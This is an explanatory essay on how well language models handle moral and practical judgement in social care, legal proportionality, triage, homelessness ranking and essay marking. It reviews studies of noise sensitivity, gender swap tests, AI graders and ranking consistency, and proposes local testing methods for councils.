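Jamie's assessor worked from four lines of notes because someone had already decided what was worth writing down. A full case file on a child in foster care can run to hundreds of pages, and a detail like the night shifts Jamie's father works may sit between a dentist's letter and three copies of the same referral. An assessor has to notice that detail before she can weigh it. In most tests of moral reasoning, the model gets a short, tidy dilemma and doesn't have to search for the relevant facts, so a good score is weak evidence that it can handle a full file.

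### Noticing what matters

In *Discerning What Matters*, Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025) tested whether models can work out for themselves which details of a case matter. They point out that whoever writes a test dilemma does much of the model's work by cutting the clutter, picking verbs such as "steal" or "lie" that flag the problem, and ending with a choice between actions. Readers also assume that any detail left in the text matters.

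The researchers asked for five things about each story:

1. the morally relevant features, up to five
2. a weight for each feature, adding up to 100
3. the reason each feature matters
4. the action the person in the story should take
5. any other information that might be relevant.

The researchers tested GPT-4o, o1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Flash, DeepSeek V3 and Llama 3.3. All six models date from 2024 or early 2025, and the revised paper of March 2026 reports the same six. For comparison, 22 members of the public responded to a few stories each, and the researchers kept the best response to every story. Nearly 600 other people then chose the better answer in each pair they were shown, on each of the five tasks.

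Twelve of the stories came from published collections. One was the well-known case of Heinz, who cannot afford the drug that would save his dying wife. Every model matched or beat the public at every task on these twelve stories. GPT-4o had the largest lead in naming relevant features, and its score implies that people would prefer its list to the human one about 58% of the time.

The researchers made twelve more stories from unpublished narratives. They had GPT-4o remove morally loaded words, and they surrounded the relevant facts with irrelevant ones. In one story, Ethan, who volunteers at a cat rescue, inspects the home of a family that wants to take in a cat. The day is warm after rain, a train passes and dogs bark. Boxes cover the floor. The three children are thin, wear clothes with holes in them and try to hug him. The story never uses the word "neglect", but a child protection worker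 would think of it immediately. Ethan turns the family down and tells his boss what he saw, and she tells him not to tell anyone else. The question is what he should do next.

Repeating the recruitment and judging process with new participants and an added group of professional philosophers gave a different result. The table lists the models that differed significantly from the public.

| Task | Published dilemmas | New stories |
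|---|---|---|
| Naming relevant features | GPT-4o, o1, DeepSeek V3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet better | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3 worse |
| Weighting them | GPT-4o, o1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet better | Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Flash worse |
| Giving reasons | GPT-4o better | None |
| Recommending an action | Llama 3.3 better | None |
| Identifying other relevant information | DeepSeek V3, Llama 3.3, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash better | Gemini 1.5 Flash better |

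Claude 3.7 Sonnet's results changed most on the new stories, where people would prefer the human list of features to Claude's about 59% of the time. GPT-4o and o1 lost their lead but did not fall behind. The philosophers did no better than the public on any task.

The pattern suggests that noticing a relevant fact is a different skill from reasoning about it, since the models' reasons and recommendations held up on the new stories. The size of the reversal is less certain. The human answers came from different people in the two halves of the study, and most judges lived in North America for one half and in Britain for the other. Better human answers or different judges could account for part of the change. The researchers also compared each model's first answer with the best of several human answers. Differences in writing style may have influenced the judges too.

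Even the new stories are only a paragraph or two long, whereas the papers in *Re B*, the case of the baby with the skull fracture, ran to more than 2,600 pages.

### What the more favourable reanalysis settles

The main reply to this kind of pessimism is the June 2026 paper by Zhu and Lazar. It reanalyses MoReBench, the benchmark on which strong models' analyses had met only about 60–75% of the philosophers' criteria. It does not reanalyse the study with Ethan and the cat, which Lazar also co-wrote.

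Zhu and Lazar object that many of the philosophers' criteria required too much at once. A criterion might require a solution to be both suitable and humane, or a point to be considered "honestly", so an analysis that made the point could still fail. To measure the effect, they matched the philosophers' criteria for 100 dilemmas with criteria written by 11 models that made the same or nearly the same point. This gave 5,181 pairs, since one of the philosophers' criteria could match several models' versions. They scored the same analysis against both criteria in each pair. The analyses met the philosophers' version 81.4% of the time and the model's version 89.4% of the time. Even where the two versions were almost identical in content, the gap was 4 percentage points.

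They also counted the considerations that only one side had listed, in the 100 dilemmas where the philosophers seemed to have added the most new points. Across the same 11 models, which included GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, 5,748 considerations came only from a model and 2,542 came only from a philosopher. But many of the models' extra points were about how to write a good analysis. Of these, 816 were about connecting the reasoning to the conclusion, compared with 102 from the philosophers, and 597 were about balanced framing, compared with 103. The philosophers more often added a specific consequence, such as damage to someone's career or finances (152 against 85). Specific consequences would be more useful in an assessment of Jamie than another reminder to be balanced.

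The reply shows that the low MoReBench scores are poor evidence of bad reasoning, because the wording of the criteria lowered them. The meaning of the higher scores is less clear. After GPT-5.4 rewrote the overly specific criteria, the small model Gemma 3 4B scored 89.0, close to GPT-5.4's 89.9 and Claude Opus 4.6's 90.2. Small models may reason better than people thought, or the new criteria may cover only what almost any answer would include. There is no human score for comparison, because nobody had people write analyses of the same dilemmas.

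The reply also leaves open whether models can find the relevant facts themselves, because the MoReBench dilemmas have already been edited. Zhu and Lazar accept that a model could do well on these dilemmas and fail in messier settings. They don't claim to have solved the facsimile problem either.

### Adding noise to a clear case

Two studies from 2026 add irrelevant material to cases that are clear without it. *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (Shaw, Hahn and colleagues, 2026) puts a short emotional passage, such as a description of a pleasant picnic or a foul smell, before an unrelated dilemma. In easy cases, such as whether to help the victim of a hit-and-run, unpleasant passages made Llama 3.2 3B over 30% less likely to choose the action that followed the moral rule. Qwen3 4B became over 20% more likely to call other people's everyday actions wrong. GPT-4.1,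 a much more capable model, usually showed no significant change.

The difference between models matters more to a council than the headline figure, because a council is unlikely to buy a model as small as Llama 3.2 3B for writing assessments. But a supplier might use a small model to save money without the council knowing.

*A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (Kilov, Guyot and colleagues, July 2026) reached a more optimistic conclusion than the 2025 study Kilov also led. The researchers generated 1,000 short cases and added three kinds of noise: the emotional passages from Shaw's study, irrelevant details, and unrelated chat histories. Eight contemporary models listed the morally relevant features of each case with and without the noise, and the researchers used software to measure how similar the two lists were in meaning. The noise often changed how many features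 a model listed, but the content stayed similar in all eight models.

This method needs no answer key or grader, so it is easy to repeat on new models. However, a model that overlooks the same fact in both versions still scores as fully consistent. The researchers rely on earlier comparisons with people to show that models do well on the clean versions. A similarity score can also miss a small but important omission. If a model's list for Jamie left out only his aunt, it would still look much like the original, though the whole plan depends on her.

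The two studies may have reached different results because the researchers chose their cases differently. In 2025 they removed morally loaded words from the stories. In 2026 they used a dictionary of moral words to pick the clearest examples of each type of moral concern, so the important facts probably came with words that flagged them. Newer models may also be better. Together, the studies suggest that good current models can ignore clutter around a clearly described problem. They are weaker evidence that a model will notice thin children in clothes with holes when the file doesn't use the word "neglect".

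### How strongly a relevant detail counts

Some details should change a judgement, and a model can still give them too much or too little weight. Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, tested 22 models in November 2025, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. They started from 302 dilemmas in which one action breaks a moral rule. In one, a gang has taken hostages and killing its leader is the only way to save them. They then wrote up to three variations of each dilemma:

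- one spelled out the benefit of breaking the rule, such as preventing innocent deaths
- one described the victims' suffering vividly, with terrified screams on a recording
- one replaced the strangers with family or friends.

Nearly all the models became more willing to break the rule, most often by 5 to 15 percentage points. On average, spelling out the benefit had the largest effect. GPT-5.1 moved by only about 4 to 5 points, and turning on its reasoning mode made little difference.

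Sauter and Schirmer also surveyed 132 people on 20 of the dilemmas. People's answers shifted most when the victims were family or friends (12 points) and least when the text spelled out the benefit (8 points). Models whose answers matched people's on the original dilemmas did not necessarily shift where people did. GPT-4o mini matched people most often, on 65% of the originals, but the correlation between its shifts and theirs was only 0.28 to 0.50, depending on the variation. For GPT-5.1, the correlation was 0.03 to 0.11. These figures are imprecise because they come from only 20 dilemmas.

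People's answers are not a standard for assessors. Most of those surveyed were under 35 and from Europe, and they were told to follow their first intuition. An assessor should not favour a family because she feels close to it. Both people and models in the study also had to choose between two actions, so neither could ask a question first.

The result about spelling out benefits is still a useful warning because contributors to a case file write in very different ways. A psychologist's letter may explain at length what a child would gain from a move, while a school sends only an attendance record that suggests the child should stay. A model that responds strongly to stated benefits could give the letter more weight because of how it is written. A swap test can measure this effect by changing one detail and comparing the outputs.

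The opposite happened when a dilemma included an explicit order, such as a military command to stand down while civilians were at risk. The variations then changed many people's answers but hardly affected the models'. If models treat assessments the same way, an instruction in a council's template could outweigh facts that ought to override it.

### Proportionality in human rights cases

The study closest to an assessor's work uses judgments of the European Court of Human Rights. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?*, Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.4, released that March, the facts of recent freedom of expression cases and asked whether the state had violated that right. The facts averaged about 5,000 words, far longer than a test dilemma, but the Court had written them after hearing both sides, so it had already done much of the work of selecting what was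 relevant.

In such cases, the Court asks whether the state interfered with someone's expression, whether the law allowed it, whether the state had a legitimate aim, such as public safety, and whether the interference was necessary in a democratic society. The last question is about proportionality. A measure is proportionate if there is a pressing need for it, no milder measure would achieve the aim, and the reasons for it are relevant and sufficient.

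Assessors also judge whether a measure is proportionate, often without using that word. Two care visits a week would bring strangers into Mrs Hale's home against her wishes, while a neck alarm would deal with the main danger and intrude much less. A court considering taking a child from his parents has to ask whether a less drastic step would keep him safe.

Raina and colleagues tried three prompts. One gave the model no method, one set out the four steps as a legal expert had written them, and one had the model work out a method from the Court's official guide. Three senior law students, supervised by an expert, compared the answers with the Court's own reasoning in 22 cases. They found that nearly every answer contained nearly all four steps, even when the prompt gave no method. Their average scores for completeness were 3.95 out of 5 with no method, 4.45 with the expert's steps and 4.22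 with the guide.

GPT-5.4 was good at finding facts but less good at choosing between them. Every paragraph number it cited existed, and it cited 81–86% of the paragraphs that the Court relied on and the model could see. But it cited about 21 paragraphs per case, while the Court cited about 13. An assessor who reads such a draft still has to work out which facts decided the matter.

GPT-5.4 was weakest on proportionality. In *Tergek v. Türkiye*, a prison had withheld a letter because the prisoner's sister had enclosed 31 pages printed from the internet. The Court found the restriction proportionate. It accepted that printouts are riskier than published books, because people can hide messages in them and staff cannot reasonably check large numbers of pages. GPT-5.4 missed this practical point, and both answers the students compared scored 2 out of 5 on proportionality. One answer also relied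 on a Turkish court's ruling that a higher court had overturned. Care files carry the same risk, because an old report often stays in the file after a newer one has replaced it.

Correct predictions did not indicate good reasoning. GPT-5.4 predicted 77–82% of the outcomes correctly, but always answering "violation" would have been right 77% of the time. Answers that predicted the outcome correctly scored barely higher for completeness than those that did not (4.27 against 4.20). As printed in the paper's appendix, the last step of the expert's prompt wrongly tells the model to find a violation when the interference is justified. GPT-5.4 evidently did not follow this step consistently, or it would have got far more cases wrong, but the error makes the model's accuracy with that prompt harder to interpret.

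The paper calls the model's reasoning "substantively shallow". That seems harsh as a general description, since average scores were around 4 out of 5, but fair for the proportionality step in *Tergek*.

### AI systems as graders of reasoning

Having people grade every assessment is expensive, so organisations will want to use AI graders. Raina and colleagues had GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, all released in April 2026, score the same answers that the law students scored. Each AI grader agreed with the students 96–98% of the time on whether a step was present, and all three ranked the three prompts in the same order as the students did.

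The AI graders did much worse on how complete each step was. They agreed with one another more than the students did, scoring 0.41 against the students' 0.09 on a scale where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. But the correlation between each AI grader's scores and the students' average was only 0.16 for Claude, 0.24 for DeepSeek and 0.33 for GPT-5.5.

The students' agreement score of 0.09 looks worse than it is. They gave scores within a point of each other 87% of the time, though most of their scores were 4 or 5, so chance alone would produce a lot of agreement. Still, the low score makes their average an unreliable standard. Even a perfect grader could expect a correlation of only about 0.5 with it, by the usual formula for averaged ratings. GPT-5.5's correlation of 0.33 is therefore less damning than Raina and colleagues suggest, and the AI graders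 might sometimes have been right where the students were inconsistent.

The disagreement about proportionality is more worrying. The students rated proportionality the weakest step, or close to it, with every prompt. The AI graders gave it higher scores, and with two of the prompts they scored the step about legitimate aims lowest instead. Raina and colleagues conclude that AI graders overrate the hardest step.

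Suppose a council has three AI graders check every care assessment and sends only the disputed ones to a manager. If all three are too lenient on proportionality, they will all pass a badly weighed assessment, and the manager will never see it. Their agreement would look like three independent opinions, though it could come from one shared weakness. The missed error could also restrict someone's life unnecessarily, such as by moving Mrs Hale into a care home when an alarm would have been enough.

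Using one AI model to grade another is also circular. An organisation can trust a model's verdict on whether another model noticed the relevant facts only if it already knows that the grader would notice them. Kilov and colleagues' 2026 paper compares this to students marking each other's homework, and cites research showing that AI graders can favour longer answers, answers in a particular position and their own output. Zhu and Lazar's favourable results also depend on AI graders, though mostly for the simpler question of whether an answer makes a given point.

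Human graders recruited online may use AI themselves. Kilov and colleagues cite a study that found AI was involved in up to 45% of online survey responses, and the 2025 study recruited both its public and its judges online. A council can avoid this by using its own staff. The staff could let an AI grader check that each required step is present and that every cited page exists, and grade the weighing themselves.

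### A local test on closed cases

None of these studies covers a model released after July 2026, and none uses a full case file. A council that wants to know how a current model handles its own files will have to test it. Closed files suit this well because their outcomes are known and they are not public. Raina and colleagues found in early experiments that models had memorised some of the Court's famous cases, but models are much less likely to have memorised a council's private records.

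The test could work like this:

1. Choose about 40 closed cases, including routine ones, in which one document made the difference. Use only a system that the council has approved for real records.
2. Have two experienced assessors read each file separately and write down what decided the case. Keep the case only if they agree. Each point in the answer key should say one thing, so that a good answer cannot fail on wording.
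3. Leave in the duplicates, the emails about parking and the outdated reports. Take out the final assessment, the decision and anything written later, because they give away the answer.
4. Pick half the files at random and remove the decisive document from each. Note whether other papers mention it, since a missing document is easier to spot when something refers to it.
5. Give the model the council's normal instructions for drafting an assessment, in a new session for each file. Don't ask what is missing.
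6. Give the same files to some assessors who haven't seen them, so that there is a human score to compare with.
7. Have staff score all the drafts without knowing who or what wrote them.

The instruction not to ask about missing material is important because real case files don't contain that question. In Kilov and colleagues' 2025 study, one of the five questions asked directly for other relevant information, and several models answered it well. Such a model might still write a confident assessment without the missing document when nobody asks.

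Suppose Jamie's case has now closed and his file is in the test. After Mr Lowe gave the assessor his sister's phone number, the sister emailed to say that she works on Friday nights and could have Jamie only on Thursdays and Saturdays. Because of that email, Jamie stayed with his foster carers and began spending Sunday to Wednesday nights with his father. The council removes the email from the file but leaves Mr Lowe's remark, "my sister'll have him". A model's draft might then deal with the sister in one of these ways:

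| What the draft says | Result |
|---|---|
| "Before setting a date, ask Mr Lowe's sister whether she can have Jamie on all three nights." | Asks for what is missing |
| "Further information about family support may be helpful." | Fails, because it would fit any family |
| Nothing about the sister, and Jamie goes home at the end of the month | Fails |
| "Mr Lowe's sister will look after Jamie while he works." | Fails badly, because it fills the gap with an unconfirmed promise |

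The draft that includes a request for more information only has to cover the fact that was in the email. It doesn't have to mention an email, since an assessor could get that fact with a phone call.

When testing a model on complete case files, staff check whether its draft uses the decisive document and gives it the importance it had in the real case. They also count the model's requests for information that is already in the file. Without this count, a model could get full marks by asking for more information about everything, and assessors would waste hours looking for documents they already had.

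Twenty incomplete files give only a rough estimate. If the responses to 16 of them include a request for the missing fact, the model's true rate could be from about 58% to 92%. Running each file several times shows whether the model is consistent on that file, but it doesn't replace testing more files.

Staff should read the four failures in full. If the missing document in three of them was a message from a relative, the council can add a line to its form asking who has spoken to each relative named in the plan. That line would also help assessors who work without AI.

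## Testing whether like cases are treated alike

A manager cannot tell from Mrs Hale's assessment how the same model would have described a man with the same falls, bathroom and daughter. Even if every sentence traces back to the record and every reason is sound, the model may still play down women's needs across fifty such assessments, and the manager can discover this only by comparing cases.

### How to run a swap test

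A swap test, which changes one detail of a case and compares the outputs, has five steps:

1. Choose a detail that should make no difference, such as a care client's sex or a pupil's name in a behaviour plan. Leave out cases where it should make a difference, such as a history of mastectomy.
2. Write a second version of each case that changes this detail and nothing else.
3. Run both versions several times. Also run a version that only rewords the original, to find out how often the model changes its answer for no good reason.
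4. Compare the recommendations, then read the drafts side by side for differences in content and tone.
5. Decide whether the difference is large enough to matter, against a limit agreed before the test.

Writing the second version takes more than changing "Mrs" to "Mr". *Sense and Sensitivity* (2026), a study of medical triage, used a language model to swap pronouns, phrases such as "52-year-old male" and words such as "wife" and "husband", and told it to change nothing else. Someone should read a sample of the results, because notes contain other clues to a person's sex, such as a weekly meeting of the Women's Institute. The test also starts from written notes, so it can't detect unfairness introduced earlier, for instance when a transcription tool got words wrong because of someone's accent.

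Repeat runs are necessary because models choose their words partly at random. Suppose a model recommends an urgent visit for Mrs Hale in 60% of runs, and for an otherwise identical Mr Hale in 70%. If the council runs each version once, the answers will differ 46% of the time. But two runs on Mrs Hale's notes would differ 48% of the time, so a single pair of drafts provides almost no evidence of whether the model treats the two cases alike.

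Models also react to harmless changes of wording. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) gave DeepSeek-R1 a set of 919 medical exam questions. Swapping the patient's sex changed the model's answer 14.9% of the time, and rewording one sentence changed it 14.1% of the time, a difference that could be due to chance. When they re-examined a published study that had found medical models sensitive to patients' gender and style of writing, only 5 of 120 tests still showed a significant effect. The same method still found clear gender bias when a model worked out people's occupations from their biographies.

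### A worked example

In this invented example, a council tries two AI tools on 100 closed cases, half about women and half about men. Each tool marks each case as needing an urgent visit or not. The council runs three versions of every case through both tools: the original, one with the person's sex swapped, and one with a few words changed but the same meaning.

| Out of 100 cases | Tool A | Tool B |
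|---|---|---|
| Rewording changed the answer | 14 | 14 |
| Swapping the sex changed the answer | 15 | 15 |
| – urgent only when the person was a man | 8 | 13 |
| – urgent only when the person was a woman | 7 | 2 |

Swapping the sex changed each tool's answers hardly more often than rewording did, so the number of changes gives little sign of bias. The tools differ in the direction of those changes. If sex made no difference, each changed answer would be as likely to favour a man as a woman. Fifteen changes would then split 13 to 2, as Tool B's did, or more unevenly less than 1% of the time, so Tool B very probably favours men. Tool A's split of 8 to 7 is as even as fifteen can be. Using equal numbers of men's and women's cases matters because any awkwardness in the rewritten versions then affects both sexes equally.

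The council must also decide how much the difference matters. Tool B recommended 11 more urgent visits per 100 cases when the notes described men. If the council assesses 1,000 women a year, about 110 of them could wait longer than if they were men, which few councils would accept. A split of 3 to 0 would be harder to interpret, because three coin tosses all land the same way a quarter of the time. With a result like that, the council should read those three cases and test more.

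### The London School of Economics study

The best-known swap test in social care examined summaries rather than recommendations. Rickman (2025), in *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care*, took descriptions of older people's needs that social workers at a London council had written between 2010 and 2020. He kept texts of 200 to 500 words, used Meta's Llama 3 to swap the sex of the person described, and discarded any pair whose sentences no longer matched in number and length, which left 617 pairs. Four models (Llama 3 and Google's Gemma from 2024, and BART and T5 from 2019) then summarised both versions at six length settings, producing 29,616 summaries. LSE's press release, *AI tools risk downplaying women’s health needs in social care* (2025), mistakenly gives this as the number of pairs.

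Gemma described men and women differently. It used "unable" (373 times for men, 276 for women), "complex" (167 and 105) and "disabled" (18 and 1) more often for men. Summaries about women more often began by describing the text instead of the person, so "text" appeared 5,042 times for women and 2,726 times for men. In one pair of summaries, written from the same notes with only the gender changed, Gemma wrote that an 84-year-old man living alone had "a complex medical history, no care package and poor mobility", but that the woman was independent "despite her limitations". A care manager who read only the summaries would probably visit the man first.

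On average, Gemma used about 5% more physical health terms for men, a modest gap. It arose because Gemma left details out, not because it made them up. Rickman searched all the models' summaries for diagnoses that were absent from the notes and found only 18. Tracing each sentence to the record would not have revealed the problem, because what Gemma wrote about the women was mostly true.

Llama 3 showed no significant difference on any measure. BART and T5 showed some significant differences, in a less regular pattern. BART's summaries described women's decisions as "unwise" 12 times and men's 5 times, a difference that could be due to chance. Rickman points out that even one such sentence in a woman's summary could influence the worker who reads it, when the summary for an otherwise identical man leaves it out.

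The study did not include reworded texts for comparison, but random sensitivity to wording would not consistently favour men across hundreds of cases. The result for Gemma also appeared in about 400 synthetic case notes. However, the finding is limited to short texts from one council, and nobody measured whether any woman received less care. According to LSE, more than half of England's councils use language models, but it is unclear which models they use.

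### Tests of newer models

All four of those models are now obsolete. In *EQUITRIAGE*, Young and Matthews (2026) tested five newer ones on 9,346 pairs of emergency department cases, built from a Boston hospital's real records with invented first names added. Each model rated how urgently the patient needed care on a five-level scale. Swapping the patient's gender changed 9.9% of GPT-4.1 Nano's ratings and 43.8% of Nemotron 3 Super's, the lowest and highest rates among the five models.

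Nemotron changed its ratings most often, but DeepSeek-V3.1 disadvantaged women most. Nemotron's changes went almost equally in both directions, with men coming off slightly worse, so it resembles Tool A with far more noise. DeepSeek-V3.1 resembles Tool B, because it rated the woman as less urgent about 2.15 times as often as the man. The ratio was 1.34 for Gemini 3 Flash and close to even for the other two models. The swap changed 11.7% of Gemini's ratings, while rerunning identical text changed only 0.4%. However, reruns don't measure sensitivity to harmless rewording, so the direction of the changes is stronger evidence.

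The result can also depend on which details the tester swaps. Gemini's bias against women appeared only when the first name and the stated gender changed together. Changing the gender alone produced an even split, so a test that swapped only pronouns and titles would have missed the bias.

Removing the name, age and gender cut the share of Gemini's ratings that changed between the two versions to 0.5%. This is largely expected, since the versions then become almost identical, but the ratings also agreed with the nurses' nearly as well as before. A council could also hide names and sex from a model, though Mrs Hale's assessment would make little sense without her age. Asking the models to reason step by step increased the number of changed ratings for four of the five models and reduced agreement with the nurses for all of them.

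### Ranking homeless households

A swap test compares two versions of the same person's case. Services with more applicants than places also have to compare different people. In *Street-Level AI*, Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2025) tested whether models can do this for homeless households in St. Louis, Missouri.

Their first experiment used ten pairs of households from an earlier study of 458 members of the public. One household in each pair would get transitional housing, which is long-term and comes with support, and the other would get a place in an emergency shelter. Eight models, including GPT-4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash, made each choice ten times. When the models saw only facts such as income and disability, they favoured the needier household in some pairs and the one with better prospects in others, much as the public had. When they saw only a prediction of who would become homeless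 again, each model consistently followed one principle, and seven of the eight favoured the household at lower risk.

The second experiment was closer to the real task. The researchers used questionnaires from 325 single adults, 698 families and 561 young people who had sought help between 2021 and 2024. To keep these confidential, they used only two small models that could run on their own computers, Llama 3 8B and DeepSeek 7B. Each model compared about 40% of all possible pairs. An algorithm then turned the results into a ranking. It simulated a walk between households that tended to move towards whichever one the model had judged more vulnerable, and ranked the most visited households highest.

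Each model produced two rankings of each group. The table compares these rankings with each other and with two scoring tools that St. Louis used, the VI-SPDAT questionnaire and a medical frailty score. A correlation of 1 means the same order, 0 means no relation and −1 means the reverse order.

| Correlation of the model's ranking with | Llama 3 8B | DeepSeek 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Its own second ranking | 0.13 to 0.25 | 0.03 to 0.48 |
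| VI-SPDAT | −0.20 to −0.07 | 0.04 to 0.22 |
| Medical frailty score | −0.03 to 0.12 | 0.03 to 0.16 |

So a household's place in the queue would have depended heavily on which run the city used. Among the single adults, living in a car had a small effect in both Llama's first and second rankings, but in opposite directions. Unanswered questions also affected the order.

The researchers then checked which households had received intensive help. Among single adults, VI-SPDAT ranked a person who got it above a person who didn't 69% of the time, compared with about 62% for Llama and 51–52% for DeepSeek. Chance would give 50%. For families and young people, neither the tools nor the models did much better than chance. This is partly because help depends on what housing is free that week, so the comparison is weaker evidence against the models than the inconsistency in each model's own rankings.

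### Stable rankings and circular preferences

The instability was fixable. *Can LLMs Rank?* (Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues, 2026) tested three small models on the same households and on emergency patients. Any two runs of the same model now put roughly 93–97% of pairs in the same order. Both studies used Llama 3 8B, so a better model can't explain its improvement. The 2025 prompt asked which household should get transitional housing and allowed no explanation. The 2026 prompt defined vulnerability and asked for a short reason, and the researchers had revised it repeatedly to make the answers more consistent. They found that asking for a reason helped, although the reason occasionally supported the household the model had not chosen.

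Rankings can be consistent from run to run even when the comparisons behind them contradict each other. For example, a model might compare three people who need the one occupational therapist free this week. It puts Mrs Hale ahead of Mr Webb, Mr Webb ahead of Mrs Osei, and Mrs Osei ahead of Mrs Hale. No order satisfies all three preferences, so who comes first depends on how the software happens to break the cycle.

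The researchers counted these circles with a measure from 1940, the coefficient of consistency:

ζ = 1 − (circular triples ÷ the largest possible number of circular triples)

A judge who makes no circular triples scores 1. One who decides every pair in a large group by coin toss makes about a quarter of all triples circular and scores close to 0. The three models scored between 0.79 and 0.93, so about 2–5% of their triples were circular. Llama had the fewest circular triples on all four datasets. Qwen's rankings were the most stable between runs on all four, but it had the most circular triples on three of them. A council that checked only circularity or only stability could therefore choose the wrong model.

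The council takes 30 representative people, has the model compare all 435 pairs, and counts the circles, where the model ranks A above B, B above C, and C above A. If there are many, the judgements conflict, and collecting more of them won't help. If there are few but the full rankings still vary between runs, the model needs to compare more pairs. Each person should be listed first in about half of their comparisons, because presentation can affect the model's choice. *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* (Oh and Demberg, 2025) found that relabelling two options from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" often reversed an older model's preferences about whom a self-driving car should spare.

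### Local justice

A stable ranking without circles can still follow the wrong rule. The social theorist Jon Elster used the term *local justice* for how institutions develop their own principles for sharing out scarce goods. These principles can conflict even when each is respectable. American homelessness services put the most vulnerable household first, while medical triage often gives priority to the patient who will benefit most.

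Say there is one transitional housing place in St. Louis and two applicants. Mr Dunn has slept outdoors for three years and may well become homeless again even with help. The Reyes family lost their flat last month and would very probably stay housed. Giving the family the place would arguably do more lasting good, and a charity spending its own money might reasonably do so. But federal policy requires the city to take vulnerability into account, and Mr Dunn has been waiting under that rule. If the city wants to change its priorities, it should do so publicly, where people like him can object. A model whose drafts follow a different principle would change those priorities without anyone having decided to.

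The prompt given to the seven models that favoured lower-risk households mentioned need but didn't specify which principle decided who should come first. A council should therefore write its own rule into the instructions, then test the model on pairs like Mr Dunn and the Reyes family, where the likely principles give different answers. If the needier applicant would also benefit more, the result can't show which rule the model is following.

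Local rules can be bad too. Critics of VI-SPDAT have found racial bias and weak predictions, and it has fallen out of favour, so a model's assessment is not necessarily poor because it differs from a VI-SPDAT score. The rules can also be unclear. A council may tell caseworkers to help the most vulnerable while their managers judge them on how many households stay housed. The council then has to settle its own priorities before it can test whether a model follows them.

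### Consistency as a warning sign

Testing consistency can also help with a single case. In *Is This Your Final Answer?*, Wu, Jiang and Aragam (2026) put an irrelevant sentence before a question and measured how much the model's answers changed. For example, they added a remark about tourists at a castle before a sum about visitors to Buckingham Palace. Their main comparison covered 16 models, with 30 answers to each original question and 30 to versions with added sentences.

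Stable answers were more often right. On arithmetic problems, a randomly chosen correct answer was more stable than a randomly chosen wrong one about 92% of the time, compared with 86% when the researchers measured stability by repeating the same question. On school statistics questions the figure was 60%, not much better than chance. The models gave the same wrong answer to some of these questions however the researchers introduced them, probably because of a shared misconception.

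All these tests had right or wrong answers, and none involved casework. A council can still use the method by running Jamie's file five times, each time with different irrelevant emails at the front. If the model recommends sending him home in three drafts and keeping him in foster care in two, the assessor knows that its recommendation is unstable. If all five agree, she has learned little, because a model that misreads his father's night shifts may misread them every time. If a model consistently understates women's needs, as Gemma did in its summaries, repeating only the women's cases won't reveal it. *Can LLMs Rank?* also acknowledges that counting circles cannot expose a judge that is biased in a perfectly consistent way.

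### The objection that caseworkers disagree too

Defenders of AI tools reply that two caseworkers given the same file will often disagree, so demanding perfect consistency from a model is unfair. This argument has some merit. Young and Matthews cite many studies in which emergency staff treated women with heart problems less urgently than men. A model with a small bias could improve on the people it assists.

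Caseworkers may be more consistent than the objection assumes. *Discretionary Trees* (Pokharel, Das and Fowler, 2024) studied decisions that St. Louis caseworkers made between 2007 and 2014, before the city had a scoring formula. A program trained on past decisions predicted who would get emergency shelter or transitional housing with a score of about 0.95, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Short rules of thumb scored 0.76 for shelter and 0.87 for transitional housing, so the caseworkers were also following subtler patterns. Households that got more intensive help than the simple rules implied tended to benefit more than households chosen at random. Those that got less intensive help than the rules implied did not lose more than would be expected.

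These scores aren't comparable with the models' 62% and 52% in *Street-Level AI*, because the program had learned from the caseworkers' decisions and the models hadn't. The benefits are also statistical estimates. Predictable decisions can also be unfair. The short rules sent women under 19 to transitional housing, along with low-income men who were under 23 or had called the hotline before, so part of the consistency came from treating the sexes differently. This difference may reflect whom each shelter accepted, or bias.

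A model's mistakes can also affect more people than a caseworker's. A caseworker who underrates women's needs affects only her own clients, and a colleague may correct her. A model that a whole city uses repeats that mistake across the city, and running it again does not provide an independent second opinion. However, a council can test a model on a thousand cases with details such as gender swapped before using it on any clients, which it could not ask of a caseworker.

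The council can find out how its own staff compare with Tool B by giving them the swapped cases as well. Each assessor should see only one version of a case, since anyone who read about both Mrs Hale and Mr Hale would guess the purpose of the test. If the assessors also recommend urgent visits more often for the men, rejecting Tool B won't be enough to make the service fair.

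## Marking pupils' work and writing support plans

Exam boards have long assumed that two people will sometimes give the same essay different marks. To limit the differences, they give markers a rubric (in England, a mark scheme), which lists the criteria and describes work at each level. In second marking, another examiner marks the same work independently. When teachers mark their own pupils' coursework, the exam board moderates the marks by re-marking a sample from each school and adjusting the school's marks if they are too generous or too harsh.

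A mark scheme leaves a lot to judgement. Fox, Samra and Jung (2026), in *LLM Performance on a Real, Double-Marked GCSE Benchmark*, print one for a creative writing question in the style of the GCSE, the national exam that pupils in England, Wales and Northern Ireland take at about 16. The scheme gives 24 of the 40 marks for content and organisation, including whether the pupil communicates "clearly and imaginatively", and 16 for technical accuracy. Deciding whether a story is imaginative requires the marker to think about it, while spelling mistakes can simply be counted.

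### Comments that would fit any story

In this invented example, Kofi, who is 15, answers that question with a story about an unexpected visitor. It includes these lines:

> Nan put out two plates. She's put out two plates every night since March. I sat in my own chair because nobody sits in Grandad's. Grandad died in March and Nan couldn't accept it. Then someone knocked and Nan said, "That'll be him."

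His teacher pastes the story and the mark scheme into a language model and gets this comment:

> You communicate clearly and imaginatively, and your tone suits your audience. Your story has a coherent structure and a good range of vocabulary. To improve further, vary your sentence structures and check your spelling and punctuation.

The comment covers every criterion and would pass a surface check, but it would also fit most of the other stories in Kofi's class. The advice about sentence structures is poor, because short, flat sentences suit a boy who is trying not to talk about something. A teacher who had thought about the story might write:

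> I'd worked out from the plates that Grandad was dead, so you didn't need to tell me. The knock might be scarier without that sentence.

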